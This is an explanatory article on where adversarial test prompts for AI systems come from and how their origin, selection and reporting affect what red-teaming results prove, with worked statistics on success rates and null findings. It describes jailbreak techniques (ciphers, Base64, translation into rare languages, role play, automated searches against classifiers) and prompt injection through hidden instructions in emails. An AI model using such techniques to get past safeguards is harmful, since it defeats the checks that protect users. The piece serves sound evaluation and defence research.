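# Where adversarial test prompts for AI systems come from, and how their source affects what they prove

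## What an adversarial test prompt is and what its provenance records

An adversarial test prompt is an input meant to test whether an AI system will behave in a way it should not. For example, the system might give instructions for a crime, tell a racist joke or reveal a customer's private data. Specialists and paid testers write some of these prompts, researchers copy others from ordinary users' attempts in forums or conversation logs, and programs generate a growing share.

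Such work is usually called red teaming, meaning organised testing in which people or programs act as attackers. The term comes from American war games of the 1960s, where the red team stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security specialists adopted the practice to stage break-ins, and AI developers took it from them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue that this history still influences testers, who tend to picture a hostile outsider trying to break the system and pay less attention to harm that people encounter in everyday use.

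For years researchers wrote most of the tests themselves. In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues reviewed 144 open safety datasets for language models released between June 2018 and December 2024. People wrote 70 of them by hand, and another 26 came from fill-in-the-blank sentence templates. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, users began to share attacks publicly and researchers began to collect them, though real conversations with chatbots are still rare in open datasets. Language models also became good enough to write the tests. Of the 102 datasets released from 2023 on, 21 consist entirely of machine-written prompts, and *AutoRed* (2025) generates whole adversarial prompts without a seed request. Reuse has grown too. Of the 59 datasets from 2024, 34 took some or all of their content from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before.

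Terms for adversarial testing are less settled than the practice. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definitions of the parts of a test, and *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes related attack terms in a survey of 129 papers. The best evidence on how people build and label their prompts comes from the review by Röttger and colleagues and from 22 interviews that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues held with makers and users of red-teaming datasets.

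### The parts of a test

A school might let pupils use a tutoring program during a biology exam and instruct the program not to give away answers. The *target system* is everything under test: the language model, the school's instructions, any filter on inputs or outputs, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses words. If any of these changes, the test has a different target.

Suppose a tester wants the tutor to answer "Which enzyme unwinds DNA?" This is the *base request*, the forbidden request stated plainly. In real tests, it is usually something harmful. If the tutor declines, the tester can put the question in a cipher, translate it into another language or have a character in a play ask it. This change of wording, framing or format is the *attack transformation*, and one that gets the tutor to answer is a *jailbreak*. Researchers also use "jailbreak" loosely for any text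 designed to do this, including many that no longer work. Lin and colleagues distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts extra instructions to hijack the system's task. For example, a hidden line in a worksheet might tell the tutor to mark every answer correct.

A *judge*, which can be a person or a program, then decides whether the tutor gave in. This is easy for the enzyme question, since the reply either names helicase or does not. Open-ended requests are much harder. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Scots Gaelic and Zulu. The attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases when the judge only checked whether refusal phrases were missing, but in 2.7% when the judge was a language model that also graded how specific and convincing the reply was. The team read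 50 replies from one target and found that 31 had only translated the request back into English.

The *attack success rate* is the share of base requests for which the judge counts a success. If the exam has 40 questions and the tutor gives away 12, the rate is 30%. A common version allows several attempts and counts a request as lost if any attempt works:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

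Here $n$ is the number of base requests, $q_i$ is one of those requests, $y_{it}$ is the system's reply to it on attempt $t$, $K$ is the number of attempts allowed, and $J$ is the judge's verdict. The result depends heavily on $K$. In an illustration from Nguyen and colleagues, an attack with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts.

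A *threat model* states which attackers the tester assumes, with what goals, skill, access and budget. For the tutor, the assumed attacker might be a pupil with an ordinary account and five minutes per question. An older brother who can program and run thousands of queries overnight belongs in a different threat model and would produce a different success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues say a full threat model also includes the range of requests that matter and the true criterion of success, which any actual judge only approximates.

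### What the record holds

The *provenance* of a prompt is the record of where it came from and what has happened to it since. A usable record includes the prompt's author, the author's motive, the date, the system attacked, the rule used to select the prompt, any later edits, and whether anyone has published it.

The author may be a person, a team or a program. Motive belongs in its own field because the same person writes differently depending on whether they want a prize, a research paper or the answer itself.

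The date and the system attacked matter because a model can change while keeping the same name. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran jailbreaks that users had posted online against three dated versions of GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. The jailbreaks succeeded 68.5% of the time on average against the March 2023 version and 10.3% against the November version. Plain requests without a jailbreak succeeded at almost the same rate on both (41.0% and 41.6%), so the newer version had become better at resisting these jailbreaks but hardly any stricter in general.

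The selection rule determines which prompts the collector keeps. For *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark of 313 forbidden requests, filtering the candidates they took from older datasets by whether nine popular models refused them. This suits a jailbreak benchmark, since a request that models already answer can't test a jailbreak. But if someone later sends those requests in plain form, a high refusal rate partly reflects the filter. Selection can also change the make-up of a set. For *From Seed to Harvest* (2025), researchers took 6,105 crowd-written prompts aimed at image generators, removed duplicates to reach 3,748, and kept 250 in each of four categories. Sexual content outnumbered hate eight to one in the original collection, so the balanced set no longer shows what the crowd preferred to try.

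Later edits include translation, paraphrase and shortening, and even small ones can greatly change how well a prompt works. Shen and colleagues found that changing a tenth of the words in the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate on the November version of GPT-3.5 from 0.477 to 0.857.

Publication matters because a developer can train a model on a public prompt or block it outright. The publication field should show whether a prompt has been published and, if so, when and where. Shen and colleagues found that one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord, a chat platform with invitation-only groups, to the public forum Reddit. Some users had asked others not to spread the prompts, to avoid detection.

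Existing tools cover part of this. PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming framework, stores the attacker's objective separately from the prompt. One documented version of its prompt record has slots for authors, groups, source, the person who entered the prompt and the date of entry, which is not the date of writing. It has no dedicated slot for the system attacked or the selection rule, so a tester would have to put both in the free-text description or the general metadata. In a sample record from PyRIT's *Seed Prompts*, the author and "added by" fields are empty. The record is only a teaching example, but it is consistent with the observation by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that people rarely document the choices behind their prompts.

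A prompt's provenance is who made it and how it got into the set. This can't be determined from the prompt's topic (what the request is about), its difficulty (how well a given target resists it) or its technique (the kind of transformation it uses). For example, the catalogue in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes two attacks that use the same technique, hiding a question in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. One comes from a research paper and the other from an outsider who reported it to Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

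### Two origins in one prompt

A single provenance record for the whole prompt is often not enough, because the base request and the attack transformation can come from different places. Chouldechova and colleagues define a jailbreaking method as a process that takes a system, a set of requests and a judge, and produces transformations. All three inputs may differ from those in the final test. When the system used to build the transformation is not the eventual target, the result is a transfer attack. A transformation therefore has its own provenance, separate from that of the request a tester later puts in it.

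Shen and colleagues, for example, collected 1,405 jailbreaks from users but needed forbidden questions to use with them. They had GPT-4 write 390 questions on 13 topics and combined these with 55 jailbreaks from the largest families. The work is usually described as "in the wild", but that is true only of the jailbreaks.

Source labels carry over when prompts are reused, and they can mislead readers. Of the 313 requests in the benchmark by Souly and colleagues, 35 are labeled "DAN". These come from the GPT-4 questions, but a reader could easily take them for requests that users made, because "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", is the name of a famous jailbreak that users passed around. The 221 requests that the team counts as its own also appear to mix handwritten requests with the output of two language models.

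### A case that no single label fits

Suppose a user posts a framing on a forum. A research team has a language model paraphrase it, inserts a request from a chemist, tests the resulting prompt on an older model and keeps it only because it worked there. A record of the prompt's provenance would need two columns.

| Field | Base request | Attack transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Author | A chemist on a testing team | A forum user, then a language model |
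| Motive | To probe a particular risk | The user wanted an answer; the team wanted more variants |
| Date | Day of writing | Day of the post and day of the paraphrase |
| System attacked | None yet | The user's chatbot, then the team's older model |
| Selection rule | The chemist's choice | Kept only if the combined prompt beat the older model |
| Later edits | None | Machine paraphrase |
| Published | No | The post, yes; the paraphrase, no |

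The label "real user prompt" would be the most misleading, because it implies that people send this text to chatbots, and nobody ever has. "Expert-written" would be almost as misleading, because the chemist never saw the framing and may have no skill in getting past safeguards. "Machine-generated" leaves out that a person had the idea.

The record for this case needs to include the two authors, the paraphrase, the selection rule and the model the prompts were filtered against. Without the selection rule, the success rates are misleading, because every prompt in such a set beat the older model once. The prompts' success rate against that model is therefore 100% at the time of filtering, and a newer model will tend to look safer by comparison even if it is no better. In *GPTFUZZER*, for example, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) took framings that people had posted online, had a model alter them,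 joined them to separate questions and kept the versions that succeeded.

### Twenty-eight jailbreaks

A serious collection of adversarial prompts can draw on several kinds of source. In a study published in May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether jailbreaks make a model worse at its work by running 28 of them on five Claude models. Fifteen came from Anthropic's bug bounty, a scheme in which outsiders report ways past the company's safeguards. Five came from red-teaming organisations, which the study identifies as the British and American government institutes for AI safety, and seven came from research papers. The last came from a post on X, which is not among the three sources the study describes.

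None of these people wrote the requests. Many of the jailbreaks were attacks on safeguards against bioweapons, but the team put harmless multiple-choice questions from five biology benchmarks inside them, on the stated assumption that any loss of ability would carry over to harmful requests. For each question $q$, such as "Which enzyme unwinds DNA?", the team first applied one of ten prompting strategies $s$ of its own, such as an instruction to reason step by step, and then the jailbreak $j$, so that the model received $j(s(q))$. The finished prompt has three authors: whoever wrote the question, the Anthropic team, and the outsider who sent in the jailbreak.

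The catalogue lists the source of Boundary Point Jailbreaking as an academic paper, which is correct for the method. But the text came from Anthropic's own run of that method, in which a program searched for strings that would get past the company's deployed classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations. The run yielded 135 strings, and the team drew one at random for each question. The catalogue entry doesn't record that a program wrote the text or that it did so against one company's defences.

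The mix of jailbreaks affects the main result. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its benchmark performance on average, and the strongest, Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning effort, lost 7.7%. Of the 28 jailbreaks tested, 19 use ciphers, and complex ciphers reduced the weaker models' performance much more than role play or injected instructions did. A set with fewer ciphers would probably have shown a smaller gap between the models.

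## What a finding can show, and when its source matters

Suppose a tester gets a school's tutoring program to reveal an exam answer. Whether the prompt's source matters depends on what the tester wants to claim about the program.

The most modest claim is that the failure is possible. One success is enough to show this if someone else can reproduce it, and the result is then an existence finding. Chouldechova and colleagues note that testers often use red teaming as an "existence proof". Their criticism of attack success rates mostly doesn't apply to this use, because the testers aren't trying to measure anything.

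A prevalence claim is about how often the failure happens in a stated body of use, such as 2 in every 1,000 exam sessions at this school. It needs a sample of those sessions. A claim about attacker effort is about how much effort a particular kind of attacker needs to cause the failure, for example that an untrained pupil can get an answer within five minutes. It needs a record of the attempts, including those that failed. A developer may also claim that the tutor resists a whole class of attackers, such as anyone with an ordinary account and an hour to spare. The evidence for this is a set of attacks that didn't work, so its strength depends on how good those attacks were.

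People easily mistake evidence that a model can do something for evidence that it does so often or easily. Bureau of AI's *How to Validate a Scary AI Red Team Result* discusses reports that covert testers got Claude and ChatGPT to produce viable proposals for terrorist attacks. The prompts and scoring criteria weren't known, nor was it clear who had judged the proposals viable or whether anyone had rerun the tests. Even if the reports are accurate, they show only that the models can produce such proposals, not how often they do or how much work it took to get them.

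### Evidential weight

The evidential weight of a finding is how far it should change one's confidence in a claim. The usual measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the finding would be if the claim were true with how probable it would be if a rival claim were true:

$$\Lambda = \frac{P(\text{finding} \mid H_1)}{P(\text{finding} \mid H_0)}$$

Here $H_1$ might be "the tutor has a weakness" and $H_0$ "it has none". Multiplying the old odds by the ratio gives the new odds, so someone who starts at even odds and sees a finding with a ratio of 10 should end at 10 to 1. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the finding doesn't help choose between the two hypotheses.

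Some statisticians and philosophers, called likelihoodists, think scientists should report only this ratio and leave each reader to combine it with their own starting odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood* describes their position. This approach suits safety testing quite well, since a developer and a regulator who start from different odds can still agree on what a test adds.

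The weight of a finding always depends on which two hypotheses are being compared, so a successful prompt can favour the lower of two failure rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example with 520 independent prompts and possible failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. If no prompt succeeds, the result favours the lower rate by a factor of about 14. If exactly one succeeds, it still favours the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a system with a 1% failure rate would be expected to fail about five times. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, one success favours the higher rate, but only by a factor of about 1.5. In each case, though, one reproduced success is practically conclusive evidence that the system can fail.

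The ratio also compares only the hypotheses put into it. If 40 of the 520 prompts succeeded, the result would overwhelmingly favour a success rate of 1% over 0.5%, though the true rate would probably be near 8%. In *Severe Testing*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (2025) objects to likelihood-based tests partly because a hypothesis can fit the data much better than its chosen rival and still be badly wrong.

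### When testers find nothing

Suppose that a source of prompts would find an existing weakness with probability $q$. If the weakness exists, the source misses it with probability $1-q$. If there is no weakness, and the judge raises no false alarms, the source is certain to find nothing. Finding nothing therefore favours "no weakness" by

$$\frac{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{no weakness})}{P(\text{nothing found} \mid \text{weakness})} = \frac{1}{1-q}$$

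This is 10 for a source with $q = 0.9$ and 1.25 for one with $q = 0.2$. Someone who starts at even odds should end up 91% confident that there is no weakness in the first case and 56% confident in the second, even if the two test reports are identical.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a risk isn't low just because nobody has identified it. It adds that the red team's make-up and instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can all change the results. Each of these can affect $q$.

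Mayo reaches a similar conclusion from a rival theory of evidence, in which data support a hypothesis only to the extent that it has passed a severe test. A severe test is one that would probably have shown the hypothesis to be false if it were false. For the claim that the tutor has no weakness, this probability is $q$. Both likelihoodists and severe testers would therefore want to know $q$ before relying on an empty report.

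Testers rarely know $q$. To estimate it, Kaur recommends a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability in question, and measuring how often the testers' procedure finds that capability. The school could plant a weakness in a copy of the tutor and give the copy to ten teams without telling them about the weakness. If nine find it, $q$ is roughly 0.9 for weaknesses like the planted one. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedures succeed on them.

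The simple formula also assumes that the source never succeeds against an acceptable system. This is often unrealistic, because "acceptable" usually means low risk and a strong attacker may get something out of almost any model. Kaur therefore uses two success rates, $q_1$ for a system with elevated risk and $q_0$ for an acceptable one, and the weight of a null result becomes $(1-q_0)/(1-q_1)$. With invented values of $q_1 = 0.9$ and $q_0 = 0.1$, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that the system is acceptable by 9. If $q_0$ is 0.85, it multiplies them by only 1.5. When an attack succeeds equally often against both kinds of system, its failure is no evidence of which kind is being tested, so a high success rate doesn't by itself make an attack a good test.

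A further difficulty is that likelihoodists accept a ratio only when each hypothesis assigns an exact probability to the finding. "The tutor has some weakness" doesn't, because $q$ depends on which weakness it is. Suppose a weakness is equally likely to involve role play or ciphers, and a team would find a role-play weakness with probability 0.9 and a cipher weakness with probability 0.2. The average is 0.55, so a clean report favours "no weakness" by a factor of 2.2. But if there is a weakness, it is now eight times as likely to involve ciphers as role play, so a second clean report from a team with the same habits adds a factor of only about 1.4. Someone who treated 0.55 as a fixed property of the method would wrongly count another 2.2. A team that knew ciphers well would be a much better choice for the second test.

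Tests are also easy to miscount. According to Kaur, an expert who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because the attempts aren't independent. A second trial would need a different tester or a new random seed, and would use no information from the first.

### When a random sample contains no failures

For prevalence there is a simple rule, which medical researchers use when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. Suppose that the tutor fails in a proportion $p$ of exam sessions and that a tester draws $n$ sessions independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can then ask how large $p$ would have to be for a clean sample to be a 1-in-20 event:

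$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 sessions without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the tutor fails in less than about 1% of sessions, because any higher rate would have produced a clean sample less than 5% of the time. This is an upper limit, not an estimate of the true rate, which might be far lower or zero.

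The method needs many prompts when failures are rare. By Kaur's figures, a system that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of getting through 520 without a failure. Kaur also considers a regulator who starts from even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. This regulator needs a likelihood ratio of 100. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts without a failure to favour a failure rate of 0.5% over 1%, and 92,097 to favour 0.005% over 0.01%.

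The bound also depends on how many of the real failures the judge catches. If it catches only half, a clean sample of 300 limits the true failure rate to about 2%, not 1%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a framework for medical reviewers, recommends that before drawing conclusions from a trial that found no side effects, reviewers ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

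The rule fails for hand-picked prompts because they aren't a random sample of anything. If the tutor gives away answers whenever a pupil writes in Welsh, a tester who sends 300 clever attacks in English finds no failures, but a school in Wales could have several a day. Using attacks that are harder than ordinary questions makes the bound conservative only if the attacks cover the situations in which the tutor fails, and the tester has no evidence that they do. Kaur makes the general point that if the failures all occur on inputs that the test almost never includes and users send constantly, a test that finds no failures places no limit on the failure rate in use.

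The same problem arises in drug safety with spontaneous reports, which doctors and patients send in when they happen to suspect a side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Hand-picked examples of successful adversarial prompts have a similar defect, because they come from people who went looking for failures.

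A large set of prompts may contain few independent tests. If a tester writes 20 prompts and a program paraphrases each into 25, paraphrases of the same prompt will tend to succeed or fail together. The standard correction divides the sample size by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ measures how strongly their results are correlated. With $m = 25$ and a modest $\rho$ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones. If none of them succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate rises from 0.6% to roughly 2%.

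### One prompt from three sources

All this seems to make origin important. But there is a fairly strong argument that it isn't:

1. A model's response depends on the text it receives and on its settings. The author's identity is not part of the input.
2. Identical prompts sent to the same target system therefore have the same chance of causing a failure.
3. What a test shows about a system depends only on the prompt and the response.
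4. So the origin of a prompt makes no difference to what the test shows.

Suppose the same sentence reaches a tester from three sources. An expert wrote it on the sixth attempt of an afternoon. A researcher found it in a random sample of 20,000 exam sessions. A search program tried 40,000 candidates against the tutor and ranked this one highest. The tester sends it to the tutor in 50 new sessions, and the tutor reveals the answer in 30.

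For the existence finding, the argument is right. The tutor can fail in this way, and this sentence makes it fail about 60% of the time, whoever wrote it. The first two premises hold as long as the target really is the same. (If a filter also looks at the history of the user's account, that history is part of the input and the tester has to hold it fixed.)

The third premise fails. Only the researcher's copy supports an estimate of how common such attacks are. If it was the only successful attack in the sample, the estimate is about 1 in 20,000 sessions, with a wide margin of error. The expert's and the program's copies support no such estimate, and they don't show that any pupil will ever type the sentence.

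The routes also differ in what they show about the effort needed to find a prompt that works. The expert needed six attempts and some training, while the program needed 40,000 queries, which a school would probably notice. The pupil in the log apparently needed neither training nor repeated attempts, and the rest of the sample would show how many other pupils tried and failed. Once somebody posts the sentence online, anyone can use it with almost no effort, but finding another still takes work.

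Suppose instead that the tutor refuses all 50 times. If the prompt was the program's best candidate out of 40,000, the other 39,999 probably don't work either, so the refusals are evidence that a very large search failed. If the prompt came from the log, the refusals show only that one pupil's idea didn't work. The prompt and the responses are the same in both cases, but $q$ is much higher for the search than for the pupil, at least for the kinds of weakness that the program can find.

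The name on a prompt seems to matter only as a clue to how someone found and selected it. If a pupil and a professor searched in the same way, with the same effort and the same rule for choosing what to keep, their results would have equal weight. The process matters because it limits which prompts a tester can find, whatever others exist. A tester with a complete record of that process could ignore the name, but the record is usually incomplete, so labels such as "expert" and "user" often have to stand in for it.

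### Stopping at the first success and reporting selectively

According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), current red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and many leave only a terse summary in the developer's published report on the model. Readers may learn from the summary that an attack worked, but not how many attempts came before it.

Omitting the number of attempts before the first success can reverse the conclusion. One published attack that Chouldechova and colleagues examine samples 392 responses to each request. Over that many attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt becomes a 98% chance of at least one success, and a 0.1% chance becomes 32%. If readers know only that the attack succeeded within 392 attempts, the evidence therefore favours the 1% rate by a factor of 3. If they also know that the first success came on the last attempt, the evidence favours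 the 0.1% rate by a factor of about 3.4, because at a 1% rate the attack would probably have succeeded much sooner.

Philosophers disagree about whether the decision to stop matters once the number of attempts is public. Imagine one tester who stops at the first success, which comes on attempt 392, and another who plans 392 attempts from the start and gets exactly one success. The probabilities of their results are

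$$p(1-p)^{391} \quad\text{and}\quad 392\,p(1-p)^{391}$$

The factor of 392 is the same for every value of $p$, so it cancels out of any likelihood ratio. By the likelihood principle, the two results are equally good evidence about $p$. Mayo rejects the principle because it ignores what the procedure would have done in other circumstances. A tester who is willing to keep trying indefinitely will eventually report a success against any system that can fail. Mayo (2024) lists "trying and trying again" among the practices that can practically guarantee an impressive-looking effect, whether or not the evidence warrants it.

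This dispute matters less for red teaming than it might seem, because both sides need the number of attempts, and testers frequently leave it out. But Mayo's concern does matter when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1 in 200 harmless replies. If a tester makes a single attempt and the judge flags the reply, that is fairly good evidence of a failure. Over 392 attempts, however, a perfectly safe system has an 86% chance of triggering at least one false alarm, so getting a flag somewhere in the search is almost no evidence of a failure. An existence finding therefore has to be reproduced, preferably with a different judge, since the same one may repeat its mistake. Until then, the source matters even for the claim that a failure is possible, because a program that makes thousands of attempts will produce many more false alarms than a person who makes six.

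Selective reporting can also make a system look safer than it is. Suppose a system fails on 10% of prompts, and its developer tests it with 20 sets of 30 random prompts. Each set has a 4% chance of producing no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 produces none is 58%. If the developer publishes only a set with no failures, readers who apply the usual calculation will wrongly conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%. Rubin (2025) lists selective reporting and cherry-picking among the selection effects that can make a test less severe by raising the probability that a false hypothesis passes.

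An exact count can still leave out what readers need. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials. In that result, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. This puts the rate between 0.33% and 3.09% of prompts, with 95% confidence. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were judged more harmful than the refusal. Users receive one response at a time, so the relevant rate for them is per response, and readers can't calculate it from the published figures.

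## Prompts written by experts, recruited testers and contestants

Developers, governments and testing companies often pay people to attack AI systems. Whoever organises the attack chooses the testers, tells them what to look for and decides when they stop. These choices largely determine which weaknesses the testers can find.

### How organisers commission an attack

Organisers normally start with a threat model. Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024, picks a harm first and then works out who could cause it and how. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that summarises a user's emails. The harm might be data theft by a scammer, who sends an email with hidden instructions that make the assistant display a malicious link. The team also skips attacks that require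 abilities the system lacks. For example, a small model that can't read Base64 can't follow instructions written in it.

The organiser then recruits testers, who tend to belong to one of four groups. Domain experts understand the harm. A biologist can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, a security specialist whether attack code would run, and a child-protection worker whether a friendly message to a child looks like the start of grooming. Many have never tried to get past a chatbot's safeguards. Skilled jailbreakers know how to stop a model from refusing, but most couldn't tell a working recipe for a nerve agent from a plausible wrong one. Paid crowdworkers are ordinary people who take small jobs through online platforms, and their main advantage is that they are cheap and numerous. Entrants in contests and bug bounties sign up on their own initiative and usually earn money only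 if they succeed.

An open brief lets testers follow their own ideas, but Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) note in *STAR* that people tend to drift towards weaknesses that are familiar or easy to exploit. A detailed brief prevents this drift but covers only what its author thought of.

Testers may also have different kinds of access, such as a chat window, a complete product with its tools, or even a copy without safeguards. In one operation, Microsoft's team found that a video application used an outdated component, which an attacker could exploit with a doctored file to reach internal systems. Testers with only a chat window to the underlying model could not have found this flaw.

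Finally, the organiser sets a limit on time, turns or submissions, records the conversations and has someone judge them. A good record includes conversations in which nothing went wrong.

### Two studies of recruited testers

Anthropic ran the best-documented early exercise, described in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). It recruited 324 people in the United States, nearly all through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and collected 38,961 attacks on chatbots of several types and sizes. Workers could choose how to make the AI "behave badly" and received only a short list of example topics. After each message they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure. At the end they rated their own success from 0 to 4. Most earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations.

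The main finding was that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other types showed no clear trend. This finding needs some caution because the harm scores came from the same kind of scoring model that these chatbots had been trained to do well on, and the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size.

The study provides little evidence of how testers' backgrounds affected their attacks. Only 115 workers completed a demographic survey, and the team collected the data anonymously, so it couldn't link the answers to the attacks. About two-thirds of those who answered had a degree, compared with a third of the American population, and none was under 25.

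About 50 workers wrote roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of some 620 each, while the others averaged fewer than 30. This greatly reduces how much independent evidence the collection holds. If the results of one person's attacks had a correlation of even 0.01, the usual correction for clustered samples would reduce the busiest workers' 31,000 attacks to the equivalent of about 4,300 independent ones. The comparison between models is still fairly reliable, since workers got models at random and the results held up when the team controlled for the most prolific workers. But the habits of those 50 people limit the range of attacks in the collection.

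Paying workers per task also led some to write one insulting question as a template and keep changing the target and the first letter of the insult. The team observed no attack in the collection that asked for malicious code, even though the models had trained partly on Python code. In informal tests, Anthropic's own staff found that the model trained with human feedback would misbehave when asked to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no attacks of this type.

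Raters often disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three reviewers re-rated a sample of 1,000 attacks, agreement among them and the original worker was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the team reduced the ratings to success or failure.

Two years later, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to control what testers attacked. A program assembled each brief from up to five parameters. For example, a tester might have to get the chatbot to produce a stereotype about Asian women, using a medium level of pressure and pretending to use the chatbot for entertainment. The tester chose the topic. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way in 1,614 hours. The team paid them by the hour, so they had no incentive to rush.

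The study directly tested whether a tester's identity matters. The team aimed to have members of a demographic group conduct half of the attacks on that group and outsiders the other half. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers had expected members to write more realistic attacks because they would know the relevant stereotypes better.

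The identity of the judges mattered more. Members of the targeted group judged that the chatbot had broken a rule in 45% of conversations. Outsiders judged so in 38% or 39%, according to the paper's tables, although its text gives 30%. Most of the gap came from hate speech, where members flagged 50% and outsiders about 41%. Members were more likely to object to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. A developer could therefore report a lower failure rate on hate speech just by choosing outsiders as judges.

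The identity of attackers may still matter. All the testers lived in the United States and wrote in English, and the brief had already told them which group to target. Two groups of testers can also succeed equally often while finding different weaknesses, so comparing success rates would miss the difference.

The study is better evidence that the brief affects what testers try. The team sorted its conversations and three other collections into 20 topics: the Anthropic attacks, attacks from a 2023 contest at the hacker convention DEF CON, and real conversations that users had flagged as bad. Gender bias and racism, which the briefs had asked for, made up 42% of the DeepMind sample. The largest topic in the Anthropic sample was requests for help with malicious acts. Among the conversations that users flagged, 44% were about either everyday advice or software and images, but those topics made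 up at most 1.3% of any red-teaming collection. The chatbots differed between collections, which may explain part of the difference in topics. Still, nobody seems to have asked the testers to look for the failures that users flagged most often.

### Specialist teams

Professional red teams can study a product for longer and combine several skills. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude from their work at Microsoft that simple attacks often succeed as well as sophisticated ones. For example, a model that accepted text and images usually refused harmful requests in text, but often complied when the testers wrote similar instructions on a picture. The team therefore advises testers to try simple attacks before mathematical searches, which take more computation and typically require full access to the model. Because this is one company's experience without a controlled comparison, it is better evidence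 that simple attacks work than that complex ones add little.

Microsoft's testers also play users with no malicious intent. They have held long conversations as someone grieving or contemplating self-harm. They are also working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine to write guidelines for judging which replies are dangerous. In another operation, they asked an image generator for scenes with a secretary and a boss, without mentioning gender, and labelled the people in 50 images per prompt. The team argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker elicits it deliberately.

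In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming, ran a specialist test on six models using 1,849 human-written prompts. The prompts, described in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), cover eight kinds of attacker capability, such as reconnaissance and data theft, and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Spread evenly, that is about 12 prompts per combination. The worst model, whose weights anyone can download, gave a harmful and usable answer to 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

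Cybersecurity is difficult to test because defenders need the same tools as attackers. Scale's graders therefore score the request before they read the response, since a harmless response can make a malicious request look innocent. They then score how much work the response saved the user. A working scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a victim. Graders ignore cover stories, and if three partial responses add up to a working tool, they grade the model as if it had supplied the whole tool.

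The results show large differences between models on the same prompts. They don't measure how often models are misused in practice, because Scale's taxonomy determined the mix of requests. They may also understate what a determined attacker could get, since each test consisted of a single message. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that can write and run programs, and having cyber experts judge what it builds, whereas the published percentages rely on a language model's judgments.

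### Contests and bounties

A contest organiser decides what to reward but can't control who enters or how hard they try. The Arena, a website run by the testing company Gray Swan, is probably the largest current source of contest prompts. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the Arena has held 19 challenges since September 2024, tested 147 models and paid more than $1 million in prizes.

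In its latest challenge, from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke a model 157,308 times, which is 2.8% of attempts. Only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, broke a model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. The success rate therefore combines the failures of many beginners with the repeated successes of a smaller group, and it would fall if more beginners joined, even if the models stayed the same. Comparisons between models in the same contest are more reliable because much the same people attack each model. In November, the models' break rates ranged from 0.3% to 11.4%.

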